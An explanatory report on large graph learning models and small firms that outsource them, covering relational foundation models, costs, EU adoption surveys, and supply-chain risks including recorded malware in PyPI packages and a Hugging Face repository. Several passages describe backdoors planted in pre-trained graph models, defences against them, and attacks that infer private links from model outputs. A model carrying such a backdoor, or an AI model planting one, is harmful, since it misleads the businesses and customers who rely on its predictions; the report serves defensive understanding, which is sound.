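# Large graph learning models and small businesses that outsource machine learning

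## What is a large graph learning model, and how is its training outsourced?

A graph learning model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from records and the links between them. The records may be bank accounts linked by payments, or atoms linked by chemical bonds. Businesses use these models to spot fraud, recommend products and forecast demand. Training a good one takes data, skilled staff and computing power, so a business may outsource the work. Training or prediction sold as a remote service is usually called machine learning as a service, or MLaaS. The provider is the outside party that trains, supplies or runs the model, and the buyer is the business that relies on it.

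### Nodes, edges and averages

A small payments firm, for example, might have a graph with one node for each account and one edge for each transfer, pointing from sender to recipient. Nodes can carry data such as the account's age, and edges can carry data such as the transfer's amount and hour.

A node prediction concerns one account, such as whether a fraudster controls it. A link prediction concerns a pair of accounts, such as whether a transfer between them is stolen money or whether they will trade next month. A whole-graph prediction gives a single answer for an entire graph, such as whether all the accounts and transfers around one merchant in one week form a laundering ring. Some defences against tampering work only for whole-graph predictions, so a firm that scores its accounts one at a time cannot use them without adapting them.

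The standard tool for all of these is the graph neural network (GNN), which computes its prediction by repeatedly combining each node's data with its neighbours' data. The simplest way to combine them is to average. Suppose the firm records how many transfers each account makes per day. One account makes 1, and its two neighbours make 3 and 5, so the average is 3. Then somebody opens a new account, makes 15 transfers a day from it, and sends one of them to the first account. The first account's average doubles to (1 + 3 + 5 + 15) / 4 = 6, although its owner has done nothing.

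If a node and its neighbours supply *n* values with mean *m*, a new neighbour with value *x* moves the mean by (*x* − *m*) / (*n* + 1). For the quiet account above, that is 12 / 4 = 3. For a busy account with 98 neighbours and the same mean, it is 12 / 100 = 0.12. Under plain averaging, accounts with few neighbours are therefore easier to move, and an outsider can move one without access to the firm's computers.

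A working GNN does more than average. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the general step as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents a node after *l* rounds, *N(v)* is the set of neighbours of node *v*, and φ is the rule for combining, which may be the mean, the maximum or a weighted average with learned weights. *W* is a table of parameters learned in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The choice of φ matters in the example because, if the rule is the maximum, the newcomer's 15 replaces the old top value of 5 however many neighbours the account has. After *l* rounds, an account's numbers depend on accounts up to *l* transfers away. A last step turns the numbers into an answer. For a node it uses that node's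 list, for an edge it joins the lists of both ends to the edge's own data, and for a whole graph it merges everything into one summary.

Most businesses keep their data in tables rather than graphs, but converting one to the other follows fixed rules. *KumoRFM-2* (Hudovernik, López and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion for relational databases, in which a row of one table can refer to a row of another. Every row becomes a node and every such reference becomes an edge. Each node also carries a time, so that a forecast for 1 March uses only rows that existed by then. If the payments firm has a table of transfers, each transfer becomes a node, with one edge to the sender and one to the recipient. Whether a transfer is fraudulent then becomes a question about a node, while which accounts will trade next is still a question about links. Several of the models on the market can handle the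 first question but not the second.

The firm could instead flatten everything into one wide table, with a row per account and columns of totals, but this loses which details belong to the same transfer. In an example adapted from Hudovernik and colleagues, an account is suspicious only if a single transfer was both foreign and made at night. Account A has one foreign transfer at night and one domestic transfer by day, while account B has one foreign transfer by day and one domestic transfer at night. Only A is suspicious, but both accounts total one foreign and one night-time transfer, so no model that works from those totals can tell them apart. A model has to process each transfer's details together before it combines the transfers.

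### From one model per question to one model for many

Until recently, a firm that wanted a graph model trained one on its own data to answer one question. Fey, Kocijan and colleagues estimated in *KumoRFM* (2025) that building and tuning such a model takes months, though they were selling an alternative, which the paper introduced. Even if that estimate is too high, the model can't be reused for a different question. A GNN that flags fraudulent accounts doesn't predict which customers will leave, so the firm must train another model for that.

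In pre-training, the provider first trains a model on broad data, without a particular customer's question in mind. This often means hiding a link or a value in the data and adjusting the parameters until the model predicts it well. A graph foundation model is a graph model pre-trained in this way and then adapted to many tasks. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, point out two differences from older practice: the buyer's graph may come from a quite different field than the pre-training graphs, and the buyer may alter the parameters after delivery. Buyers usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on their own labelled examples. In-context learning is a newer method that leaves the parameters unchanged. The buyer sends labelled examples along with the question, and the model computes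 its answer from both in one pass.

Language models succeed partly because they absorbed facts about the world in training. A payments firm's private ledger is in no pre-training set, so *Relational Transformer* (2025) defines the task for databases more narrowly, as predicting new quantities in a new database from information available only when the prediction is requested. General knowledge still helps a little. In *RT-J* (2026), a successor to that work, Ranjan, Kothapalli and colleagues shuffled the names of tables and columns before their model made predictions, and its ranking score on yes-or-no questions fell by up to 2.1 points. A firm whose columns have names like "fld_07" can expect somewhat worse predictions from such a model than one that labels them in plain English.

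Training on the buyer's own task still improves accuracy when labels are plentiful. Ranjan and colleagues tested their pre-trained model on RelBench, a public set of prediction tasks over real databases. They scored the yes-or-no tasks by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is guessing). The model averaged 79.0% with fine-tuning and 74.5% in context, without task-specific training. The same architecture trained from scratch on each task reached 77.8%, about one point below the fine-tuned model but more than three above the in-context result. The pre-trained model has a clearer advantage when labels are scarce. On numerical forecasts, it did better with 15 examples than the best conventional pipeline did with 225. On yes-or-no tasks, the kind a fraud team faces, it led by 3.1 points with the fewest examples but had no lead with the most.

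Hudovernik and colleagues report a stronger result for KumoRFM-2, which beat the best competing supervised model on RelBench by about 5% without task-specific training. That would make in-context prediction good enough on its own for many firms. But Ranjan and colleagues could not include KumoRFM-2 in their comparison. The weights (the parameters) of both KumoRFM-2 and the earlier KumoRFM were closed. The remote interface to KumoRFM gave them no control over the examples, and the interface to KumoRFM-2 stopped working for them at a critical time. Buyers should therefore treat the 5% figure as a claim based on the makers' own tests.

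### Three meanings of "large"

*Defense-as-a-Service* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) links outsourcing to a trend towards "large graph learning models". "Large" can describe the graph, the model or the training data, and one can be large when the others are not.

KumoRFM-2 is an example of the first, because its makers built a storage engine that can serve databases of more than 500 billion rows. That figure describes how much data the system can search, and even a GNN with very few parameters can run over an enormous graph. RT-J has 86 million parameters, which is tiny beside today's language models, and it considers at most 8,192 database cells at a time, whatever the size of the database. It is large in the breadth of its training. Ranjan and colleagues pre-trained it first on 1,900 artificial databases and then on 523 real ones, drawn from a collection of 639 that covers sport, medicine,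 finance and retail. Each phase took about a day on a single machine with eight A100 data-centre chips. Building the collection took far more ingenuity than running the training. A language model proposed thousands of forecasting tasks, and automatic checks removed those that referred to missing columns or from which a model could learn nothing.

The third sense is the one that matters for the payments firm. Its own graph may hold only a few thousand accounts, so the firm lacks the breadth that a provider can sell.

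### Models on offer in 2025 and 2026

RT-J is the most openly documented of the relational models. The paper describes the training in detail, and the weights, data and code are public. The download page, Stanford STAR's *RT-J (rt-j)*, has one version for yes-or-no questions and another for quantities, each with about 85.6 million parameters. No hosting company runs the model as a service through that page, so the buyer must supply the machine. Strictly speaking, RT-J is a transformer, the design behind language models, with connections that follow the links of the database. It cannot predict links or make recommendations.

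Its licence terms are less open. RelativeDB distributes a compressed copy of the weights, *RT-J*, under what it describes as the original licence, CC-BY-NC-SA-4.0, which prohibits commercial use. Ranjan and colleagues list fraud detection in a small enterprise among the model's intended uses. Under that licence, a payments firm could experiment with the model but would need Stanford's permission before using it to block transfers.

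The commercial line began with Kumo AI, a Californian startup whose co-founder Jure Leskovec also co-wrote the RT-J paper. In April 2026 Kumo offered a free tier that let customers upload files or connect a data warehouse and receive predictions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. A fuller platform added fine-tuning and hosting in a private cloud. The chip maker NVIDIA then took over Kumo. Forbes' *Nvidia preuzima slovenački startup, posao vrijedan stotine miliona* cites an estimate of at least $400 million for the deal. While answering their paper's reviewers during the changeover, Ranjan and colleagues found that the KumoRFM-2 API did not work.

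NVIDIA reversed the policy on weights. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) announced Kumo on 21 October 2026 as a family of open-weight models for business data. Organisations can adapt the models and run them on machines they control. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* lists fraud, credit risk and demand among the uses of further Kumo models and tools.

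According to NVIDIA's *Kumo Relational Foundation Model (NIM)*, a catalogue entry from late October 2026, the download is about 10 gigabytes and needs an NVIDIA processor. Version 1.0 does classification and regression (predicting categories and quantities), forecasting and link prediction, but its licence allows only non-commercial research or evaluation. Version 1.1 is free for commercial use but does only classification and regression. A payments firm therefore could not lawfully use either version for link prediction in its business.

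NVIDIA also built version 1.1 of the model on the weights of TabICLv2, an existing model for single tables. The buyer therefore depends on both NVIDIA and the makers of TabICLv2, and published scores for KumoRFM-2 may not hold for this model.

### Four ways to outsource

Outsourcing can mean hiring a firm to train a model, downloading a pre-trained model, buying predictions, or hiring another firm to protect a model obtained elsewhere. These arrangements divide control between the business and its suppliers in different ways.

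| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who holds the parameters | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider trains a model to order | The buyer, and the provider for as long as it has access | The provider; the buyer too if the contract includes a copy | The provider during training, and afterwards whoever runs the model |
| The buyer downloads a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it | The buyer holds its own records; the provider holds the pre-training data | Both | The provider before release, the buyer after it |
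| The buyer pays for predictions by query | The buyer, with a copy of the relevant part going to the provider at each request | The provider | The provider, at any time |
| A separate firm protects the model | The protecting firm receives every input | The buyer or the original provider | The protecting firm cannot alter the model, but it can alter the answers |

Blocks and Files' *Kumo.AI trains foundation model for relational databases* (2025) describes how Kumo handled a commissioned job at the time. The client either gave Kumo access to its cloud database or uploaded files, chose the tables and the links between them, and used a short query language to state what it wanted predicted. Kumo trained and tuned the model, deciding nearly everything about how it made its predictions. The client then ran the model in batches on fresh data.

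Snowflake, a cloud data-warehouse company, lets customers install NVIDIA's open-source Kumo Engine and train a GNN inside their Snowflake accounts. The records stay in the warehouse, but the customer still relies on someone else's software to train the model. A contract can settle where the data are stored without settling who shapes the model, or vice versa.

A buyer who downloads a model can change any of its parameters, but seldom changes them all. When Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned RT-J, they froze the provider's pre-trained weights and trained a correction to add to them. Luo and colleagues note that whoever pre-trains and releases such a model could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a chosen pattern appears in its input, and that users would inherit it without knowing.

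Buying predictions requires the least of the customer but also gives it the least control. Hudovernik and colleagues describe a service that keeps no separate model for each customer. Each request includes all the context, and the service does not retain the inputs once the request is over. This design is sensible for privacy, but the customer has to trust the provider to delete the inputs, and nothing in the arrangement prevents the provider from replacing the model at any time.

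The arrangement with a protecting firm comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues. They assume that a business has outsourced its training, suspects the resulting model, and hires a second company to handle users' queries. This company receives each user's graph, queries the model with altered pieces of it, and returns the answer it judges safe. The evidence comes from benchmark experiments, not from use in an operating business, and covers only whole-graph classification. The payments firm could use this arrangement to classify a merchant's whole cluster of accounts, but it would have to share its customers' transfers with one more company.

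### Seeing inside

The access each of these parties has determines what it can check. A party with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the parameters or the training data. A party with white-box access can inspect the parameters, and sometimes the training data. Yang, Li and Li add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

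"White box" and "black box" describe a party's access to a model, so the same model can be a white box to one party and a black box to another. A provider that trains a model to order has white-box access, while its customer may see only predictions. A buyer who downloads RT-J can read every parameter and much of the training data. A buyer who downloads Kumo Relational gets the weights but cannot tell from them alone which examples produced them. Black-box services also differ in what they return. KumoRFM-2 provides explanations and numerical summaries of each record along with its predictions, which gives a customer more to examine than a yes or no, though all of it still comes from the provider.

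Providers have a commercial reason to hide the internals of their models. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intellectual Property in Graph-Based Machine Learning as a Service* that graph models have become valuable property because they are costly to train, and that thieves can use the customer interface to copy a model's behaviour or extract its training data. For the same reason, Yang, Zhou and colleagues give the protecting firm in their scheme the input graph and a limited number of queries. They assume the attacker may control the training process and hold the full training data.

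## Why do small businesses use models trained by others?

A small business buys a graph model mainly because building one costs almost as much for a small business as for a large one. A payments firm with 5,000 accounts needs an engineer, clean records and someone to watch the results, much as a firm with 5 million accounts does, but it has far fewer transactions over which to spread the expense. *CryptGNN* (Sen, Ma and Borcea, 2025), a paper on private predictions, similarly says that graph neural networks need large amounts of training data and computing power that small businesses do not have, so the owners of trained models could sell access as a service. The paper offers no measurements to support this claim, which is truer of the data than of the computing power.

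### What an in-house model costs

A small firm already owns its ledger, but a usable graph requires each account to have the same identifier in every table and each transfer to have a reliable time. Large companies often have software that helps with this. According to *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025*, a note from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 89% of firms with 250 or more staff used resource-planning software, which keeps things like orders, stock and accounts in one system. Among firms with 10 to 49 staff, 41% did. For business-intelligence software, which analyses a company's data, the figures were 69% and 11%. These figures don't measure AI use, but a firm with neither tool will probably have to pay for a good deal of data cleaning before it can build the graph.

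Labeled examples of fraud are expensive because fraud is rare. Suppose an analyst takes ten minutes to judge one account and costs 40 dollars an hour. A budget of 20,000 dollars then pays for 500 hours, or 3,000 accounts. If one account in 200 is fraudulent, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 15 frauds. Customer complaints provide more labels for free, but they arrive late and miss the frauds that nobody noticed.

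Engineers are likely to be the largest cost. If a graph model takes months to build and tune, as Fey and colleagues claimed, a firm with three questions to answer could keep one engineer busy for a year. Finding that engineer may also be difficult. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* describes a December 2025 OECD report in which half of the small and medium-sized firms surveyed named a skills shortage as their main barrier to adopting AI. In the same survey, 40% pointed to maintenance costs and 32% to hardware.

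Computing can be cheap. RT-J trained in two phases, each lasting a day on eight chips, for a total of 384 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour, that is about 770 dollars, and even fifty trial runs would cost less than 40,000. An ordinary GNN for a few thousand accounts needs far less computing. But a small firm could not easily have assembled the hundreds of databases on which RT-J trained.

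A model needs upkeep for as long as it is in use. Thieves change their habits once a model starts to block them, and a payment partner may suddenly change the format of its files. Somebody has to compare the model's predictions with what happened and retrain it when its accuracy falls.

The table below uses invented amounts to show how a firm might divide a budget of 200,000 dollars a year among these costs, and how that budget might change if the firm adapted a downloaded model instead.

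| Yearly cost | Built in-house | Downloaded and adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing records | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Labels | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Engineers | $110,000 | $40,000 |
| Computing | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Upkeep | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $120,000 |

When a small business downloads a trained model, nearly all of the saving is in engineering. The business still has to tidy its own records, and it needs labels to find out whether the model works.

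### When buying predictions is cheaper

Let *F* be the yearly fixed cost of running a model in-house, *c* the firm's own cost for each further query, and *p* the provider's price per query. The two options cost the same when

$$F + cQ = pQ, \quad \text{so} \quad Q = \frac{F}{p - c}$$

If a firm's own model has the illustrative budget of 200,000 dollars and costs 0.1 cent a query to run, while a provider charges 1 cent a query, the firm breaks even at 200,000 / 0.009, or about 22 million queries a year (roughly 61,000 a day). A firm that scores 5,000 accounts once a day makes only 1.8 million queries a year. It would pay a provider 18,250 dollars, against about 202,000 for its own model. Adapting a downloaded model lowers the break-even point to 13 million queries, still far more than this firm makes.

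Whether building a model saves money depends heavily on the provider's price. At 5 cents a query, the firm breaks even at about 4 million queries, and at 0.2 cents it needs 200 million. If the provider charges less than the firm's own cost per query, building never saves money.

Buying also has fixed costs, which the formula leaves out. Someone has to connect the service to the firm's systems, negotiate the contract and check the answers. If this work costs *S* a year, the numerator becomes *F* − *S*. With *S* at 50,000 dollars, the break-even point falls to about 17 million queries, so the firm with 5,000 accounts should still buy. But it would spend 50,000 dollars a year on this work and 18,250 on the predictions themselves. A small firm has a strong incentive to skip the checks because it can't spread their cost over as many queries as a large client can.

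### What a provider can learn from many clients

A provider with many clients may also have better data than any of them. Suppose a thief moves money through accounts at several payment firms. Each firm sees transfers into and out of its own accounts, but knows little about the account at the other end. A provider that combined the firms' records could see the history of both accounts.

The gain from pooling clients' records grows quickly with the number of clients. Suppose each of *m* clients holds a share *s* of all accounts, and a ring of thieves spreads its accounts among firms at random. The chance that both accounts in a link belong to the same client is *ms*². The chance that the pooled records contain both is (*ms*)², which is *m* times higher. With five clients that each hold 10% of accounts, separate records contain both ends of 5% of links, and pooled records contain both ends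 of 25%. For a pattern of three accounts, the figures are 0.5% and 12.5%.

Small clients gain the most from pooling. A firm with 1% of all accounts can, on its own, see the account at the other end of only about 1% of its links. If it joins a pool that covers half of all accounts, it can benefit from seeing the other end of half its links.

However, the services on the market may not offer this kind of pooling, which works only if the provider keeps its clients' records and can recognise the same account in different ledgers. KumoRFM-2 discards each client's inputs after answering, so it cannot connect an account at one client to an account at another. RT-J was trained on databases from many unrelated fields, so it learned general patterns but not which accounts trade with each other. If a provider advertises wide experience, a payments firm should therefore ask whether that means more kinds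 of data or more data from the same network. Only more data from the same network would reveal the thief's other accounts, and collecting it requires every client to let the provider keep sensitive records.

In some fields, a provider can offer useful data without combining its clients' records. Sen and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on its private collection of organic compounds and lets small start-ups use the model to screen out unsuitable drug candidates. A molecule's structure does not depend on who submits it, so the start-ups benefit from the collection without adding to it.

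### How firms obtain AI

Official surveys that report results by firm size cover AI in general, including chatbots, text analysis and image recognition. They can show how small firms tend to acquire AI, but not how many use a GNN, because they do not count graph models separately.

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's portal for public data. *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, a Brussels Times article based on Eurostat figures, reports that the most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms. Small firms use AI much less than large ones. The Next Web puts adoption at about 17% of small EU firms and 55% of large ones. The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, found almost the same gap there in 2025, with 17.2% of small firms and 57.7% of large ones using AI.

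Spain's national statistics office, INE, publishes unusually detailed figures on where firms get their AI. Its table *Artificial Intelligence* covers the first quarter of 2024, and an older table, *Artificial intelligence*, covers the first quarter of 2021. In the older table, 21.8% of firms with 10 to 49 staff and 33.9% of those with 250 or more had AI that their own employees developed. Those must be shares of the firms that used AI, because only 6.7% of the smaller firms used any AI in 2021. The figures below, from both tables, are percentages of AI-using firms, and a firm could give more than one answer.

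| How the firm obtained its AI | 10–49 staff, 2021 | 250+ staff, 2021 | 10–49 staff, 2024 | 250+ staff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own employees developed it | 21.8 | 33.9 | 17.8 | 35.0 |
| Own employees modified commercial software | 14.7 | 28.9 | 13.6 | 30.6 |
| Own employees modified open-source software | 13.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 28.8 |
| Bought off the shelf | 35.9 | 48.6 | 43.1 | 55.7 |
| Hired outside providers to develop or modify it | 39.7 | 60.9 | 29.0 | 50.0 |

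In both years, large firms hired outside developers for AI more often than small firms did, and they also bought more AI off the shelf. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) shows the same pattern for the whole EU in 2021, when 53% of large AI-using firms and 34% of small ones had systems that outside providers developed or modified.

Small firms have fewer alternatives than large ones. The 2024 column adds up to an average of 1.2 answers per small firm and 2.0 per large firm. If every small firm gave at least one answer, at least 77% of them relied on a single route. A large firm is more likely to have a second system, or staff who know how one works, when a supplier lets it down.

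The table also shows that small firms moved towards ready-made products between 2021 and 2024. Off-the-shelf purchases rose by 7 points, while contracts with outside developers fell by 11. More small firms also modified open-source software, and by 2024 this was slightly more common among them than developing a system from scratch.

Many more small firms took up AI in that period, but few built their own. Multiplying the share of firms that used AI by the share of those users with home-made systems gives the share of all firms that used AI they had built themselves. For small firms, this was 1.5% in 2021 and 1.7% in 2024, compared with about 16% for large firms in 2024. The closest category to graph models in the Spanish survey is machine learning for data analysis. By the same calculation, 2.8% of small firms and 25% of large firms used it in 2024.

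In several surveys, a lack of skills ranks ahead of cost among the reasons firms don't use AI. *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), the Italian telecoms group TIM's summary of a Eurostat report, lists missing skills as the most frequent barrier, at 70.3%. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in Spanish firms* (Fernández Cerezo, Hidalgo and Izquierdo, 2025) lists skilled labour, implementation costs and the availability of data among the main obstacles. It also reports that most Spanish firms with AI were still experimenting with it.

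Cost may explain less of the difference between small and large firms than the break-even calculation suggests. In INE's 2024 figures, among firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, 46.9% of small firms and 46.0% of large ones said the cost seemed too high, while 79.6% and 76.7% cited a lack of expertise. But these answers exclude the firms that had neither used AI nor considered it, which were about 84% of small firms and 42% of large ones. INE did not ask those firms what price would make them consider it.

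### Is a specialist provider safer?

A provider can afford security staff that its customers cannot. INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2025) reports that 21.1% of Spanish firms with an internet connection and at least ten staff used AI in early 2025, while only 16.8% of firms of that size employed a computing specialist. Even if every firm with a specialist used AI, about a fifth of the firms using AI had no specialist. Specialists are rarer still in the smallest businesses, and the 2021 edition of the survey reports that 1.4% of firms with fewer than ten staff employed one that year.

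If a small business runs its own model and has nobody to maintain it, the software may go months without updates, and nobody may notice a stranger copying the data. A provider can update the software once for all its clients. It can also spot an attack on one client and protect the others before the attacker reaches them.

The drawback of outsourcing is that clients share the provider's failures. Suppose 500 small firms each run their own model, and each has a 5% chance of a break-in every year. About 25 of them will suffer one in a typical year. If they all move to a provider with a 1% chance of a break-in that reaches every client, the average falls to 5 firms a year, but all 500 are hit together, typically one year in 100. Each firm is still better off, provided the 1% holds. It may not, because a thief who can rob 500 firms at once will try much harder than one who can rob a single firm.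 If the extra effort raises the provider's risk to 5%, outsourcing no longer reduces a firm's chance of a break-in.

Good security staff also do little about faults that the provider introduces or inherits from its suppliers. Encryption doesn't remove these faults either. Sen and colleagues designed their system to hide a client's graph from both the cloud companies and the model's owner, which would suit a payments firm that wants to keep its ledger private. But they assume that the cloud servers follow the agreed steps, and they leave the training to the model's owner. If the owner's model contained a backdoor, the system would protect the client's records but still return the backdoor's answers.

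The buyer also loses control over the service, because the provider can change the model, raise the price or close the interface. A buyer that downloads the model avoids this, since it can keep an old copy for as long as the licence allows, but it has to install security updates itself.

The break-even example gives a rough idea of what control is worth. With 50,000 dollars a year for connection and checking, the firm with 5,000 accounts saves about 134,000 dollars a year by buying predictions. If buying adds a 2% yearly chance of a serious failure that an in-house model would have avoided, the failure would have to cost 6.7 million dollars before the average loss cancelled the saving. Few firms of this size have that much to lose, so buying is better on average. But a loss of 1 million dollars could bankrupt such a firm, so the average matters less to an owner who faces that risk only once.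 The firm can reduce the risk at little cost by keeping a set of simple rules ready to take over and by requiring a person to approve any decision that would be expensive to reverse.

### Does a small firm need a large graph model?

Many small firms can do without a bought model. If fraud costs the payments firm 100,000 dollars a year, and a few simple rules (such as holding large transfers from accounts less than a week old) stop half of it, 50,000 dollars of losses remain. The bought model costs 68,250 dollars a year including connection and checking, so the firm would lose money on it even if it stopped all the remaining fraud. If connection and checking cost only 10,000 dollars, the model would have to stop about 57% of the remaining fraud to break even. Scoring accounts weekly would cut the provider's bill from 18,250 dollars to 2,600, but a thief's account could go unscored for up to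 a week.

A graph model is useful when links carry information that ordinary columns miss, such as whether an account's foreign transfer was also its night-time transfer. An analyst who suspects that this combination matters can add a column that counts foreign transfers at night, and a simple table model can then use it. The same is true of money that travels in a circle through three accounts. But a graph model can find such patterns before anyone has thought to look for them, which is more useful to a firm whose thieves keep inventing new methods than to one that sees the same few every month.

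Even a firm that needs a graph model may not need a pre-trained one. In tests by Ranjan and colleagues, the pre-trained RT-J did no better than conventional methods on yes-or-no questions when labeled examples were plentiful, and pre-training raised its ranking score by only 1.2 points over training the same design from scratch. A firm with plenty of labeled examples and a capable engineer therefore loses little by training its own model, though this result may not hold for a GNN much smaller than RT-J.

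A firm with few labels has more to gain from pre-training, but it is also the least able to check whether it has gained anything. If it tests a model on 30 known frauds and 3,000 honest accounts, a ranking score near 78% has a standard error of about 5 points, by a common approximation. Testing two models on the same accounts makes the comparison more precise, but even if their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is still about 2 points. The firm could not reliably detect an advantage of 1.2 points. To reduce the standard error of a single score to 1 point, it would need about 750 known frauds, or 150,000 accounts if one in 200 is fraudulent.

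A small business can test a provider's model before it signs a contract. It should set aside the most recent few months of records and run its simple rules, a tabular model, a small graph neural network and the provider's model on the same accounts. For each, it should count how much money the method would have saved and how many honest customers it would have blocked. If the provider's model isn't better by a margin large enough to detect in such a small test, the business has little reason to accept the extra dependence on the provider.

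## What can go wrong in the supply chain, and what has?

Several parties help supply the model a small business buys. Somebody collects the training data, outside programmers write the software libraries, the provider trains the model, a website may distribute it, and a hosting company may run it. The payments firm usually has a contract with only one of these parties, but any of them could alter the model or expose data.

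| Stage | Who could alter the model or its answers | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose records or labels enter the graph | Private links between accounts |
| Software libraries | The maintainers, or a thief with their credentials | Passwords, keys and files on any machine that installs the library |
| Training | The provider's staff, or an intruder on its machines | Clients' records and the finished parameters |
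| Model repository | The publisher, the site's operator or an impostor | Files on the buyer's machine, if the download contains code |
| Hosting service | The host, or the provider through an update | Every query and answer |
| Buyer | Staff who fine-tune the model or set its thresholds | The model's behaviour, which a client can copy from its answers |

A thief may put records into the training data without breaking into any system, by opening an account and sending a few transfers. Altering a software library is harder, but a single altered library can reach everyone who installs it. Attackers altered libraries more than once in the first half of 2026.

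### Recorded incidents: software libraries

Developers usually build graph models from packages of ready-made code, and each package may install several more. The code runs with the permissions of whoever installs it, so a malicious package on an engineer's laptop can read the same ledger and keys as the engineer.

PyPI is the public index from which Python programmers install most of their packages. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers obtained publishing credentials through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. They then released malicious versions of the popular packages LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, and Telnyx, which connects them to a telephone service. The added code ran on installation, collected passwords, keys and files, and sent them to the attackers.

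The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would be about 258,000 times over that period. A little under half of all installations therefore took the newest version automatically, while the rest were set to use a particular older one. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

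A firm can avoid many attacks of this kind at no cost by setting its installer to ignore any version less than three days old. PyPI quarantined the malicious Telnyx release after 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a three-day delay would have kept out both packages. A lock file adds protection by recording a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. But delaying new versions also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends also scanning for known vulnerabilities.

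Another attack affected PyTorch Lightning, a library that developers use to train neural networks. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces a warning from the library's maintainers that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. The maintainers told users to assume their systems might be compromised, replace every exposed key, rebuild the affected machines and return to version 2.6.1. As of their last update, on 12 May 2026, they were still investigating how the code got in.

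Neither report describes anyone altering a model, though malicious code on a trainer's machine can often overwrite the training data or parameters as easily as it can read a password. A client that only buys predictions never installs these packages, but a thief with the provider's keys might still reach the client's records.

### Recorded incidents: model repositories

A model's weights are just numbers, but a download often includes scripts that load them. In May 2026 an attacker exploited this on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attacker imitated the name of a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, and copied its description almost word for word. The one important change was an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded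 a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

The page reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

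Inspecting the download would not have shown everything the script could do either. The script fetched its instructions from a separate public web page, so the attacker could change its behavior without touching the repository. A small buyer is safest if it follows the link from the developer's own website and refuses to run any script it doesn't understand, though this would not protect it from an attacker who had taken over the developer's real account.

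Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a July 2026 intrusion into the company's own systems, with unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published packages were clean. It still advised all users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face had not yet finished checking whether the intrusion affected customers' data. According to the software company Elastic, it later concluded that the only customer content accessed was solutions to security challenges, held in five datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading too much into such findings, since the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder could not have published one. A buyer with a model from the site had no specific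 reason to discard it, but could reasonably compare its checksum with one recorded before the breach.

None of these incidents is a documented case of a backdoored graph model in commercial use. Researchers such as Luo and colleagues planted the backdoors in their own graph models as experiments. But a commercial case would probably not appear in public records. Stolen passwords and strange network connections attract attention, and 13 users reported the malicious LiteLLM releases to PyPI, the first within 80 minutes. A backdoored model doesn't have to connect to anything, and it gives ordinary answers until the trigger appears. A payments firm that lost money to one would probably blame the loss on an ordinary model error.

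### Laboratory demonstrations: revealing private links

A graph model can leak data even when every supplier is honest. A GNN combines each node's data with its neighbours', so linked nodes tend to get similar outputs. For example, if two accounts make 2 and 10 transfers a day and are linked only to each other, a model that averages each account's figure with its neighbours' uses 6 for both, whereas it would use 2 and 10 if they had no links. An outsider who notices that two quite different accounts get nearly identical outputs can guess that they trade with each other.

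*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He et al., 2021) introduced an attack that uses a model's outputs to infer which nodes are linked. In the simplest version, the attacker queries the model on many nodes, compares the probabilities it returns, and guesses that the most similar pairs are linked. Attackers with more information, such as the nodes' data or some of the real links, can train a second model to make the guess. The attacks worked on eight real datasets, with an AUROC above 95% in several cases.

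Reconstructing a whole ledger is harder than that figure suggests. An attack with an AUROC of 95% might find 75% of the links while wrongly flagging 5% of the unlinked pairs. A graph of 5,000 accounts has about 12.5 million pairs, of which perhaps 20,000 trade with each other. The attack would find 15,000 of these links but also wrongly flag about 624,000 unlinked pairs, so only about 2% of the pairs it flagged would be real links.

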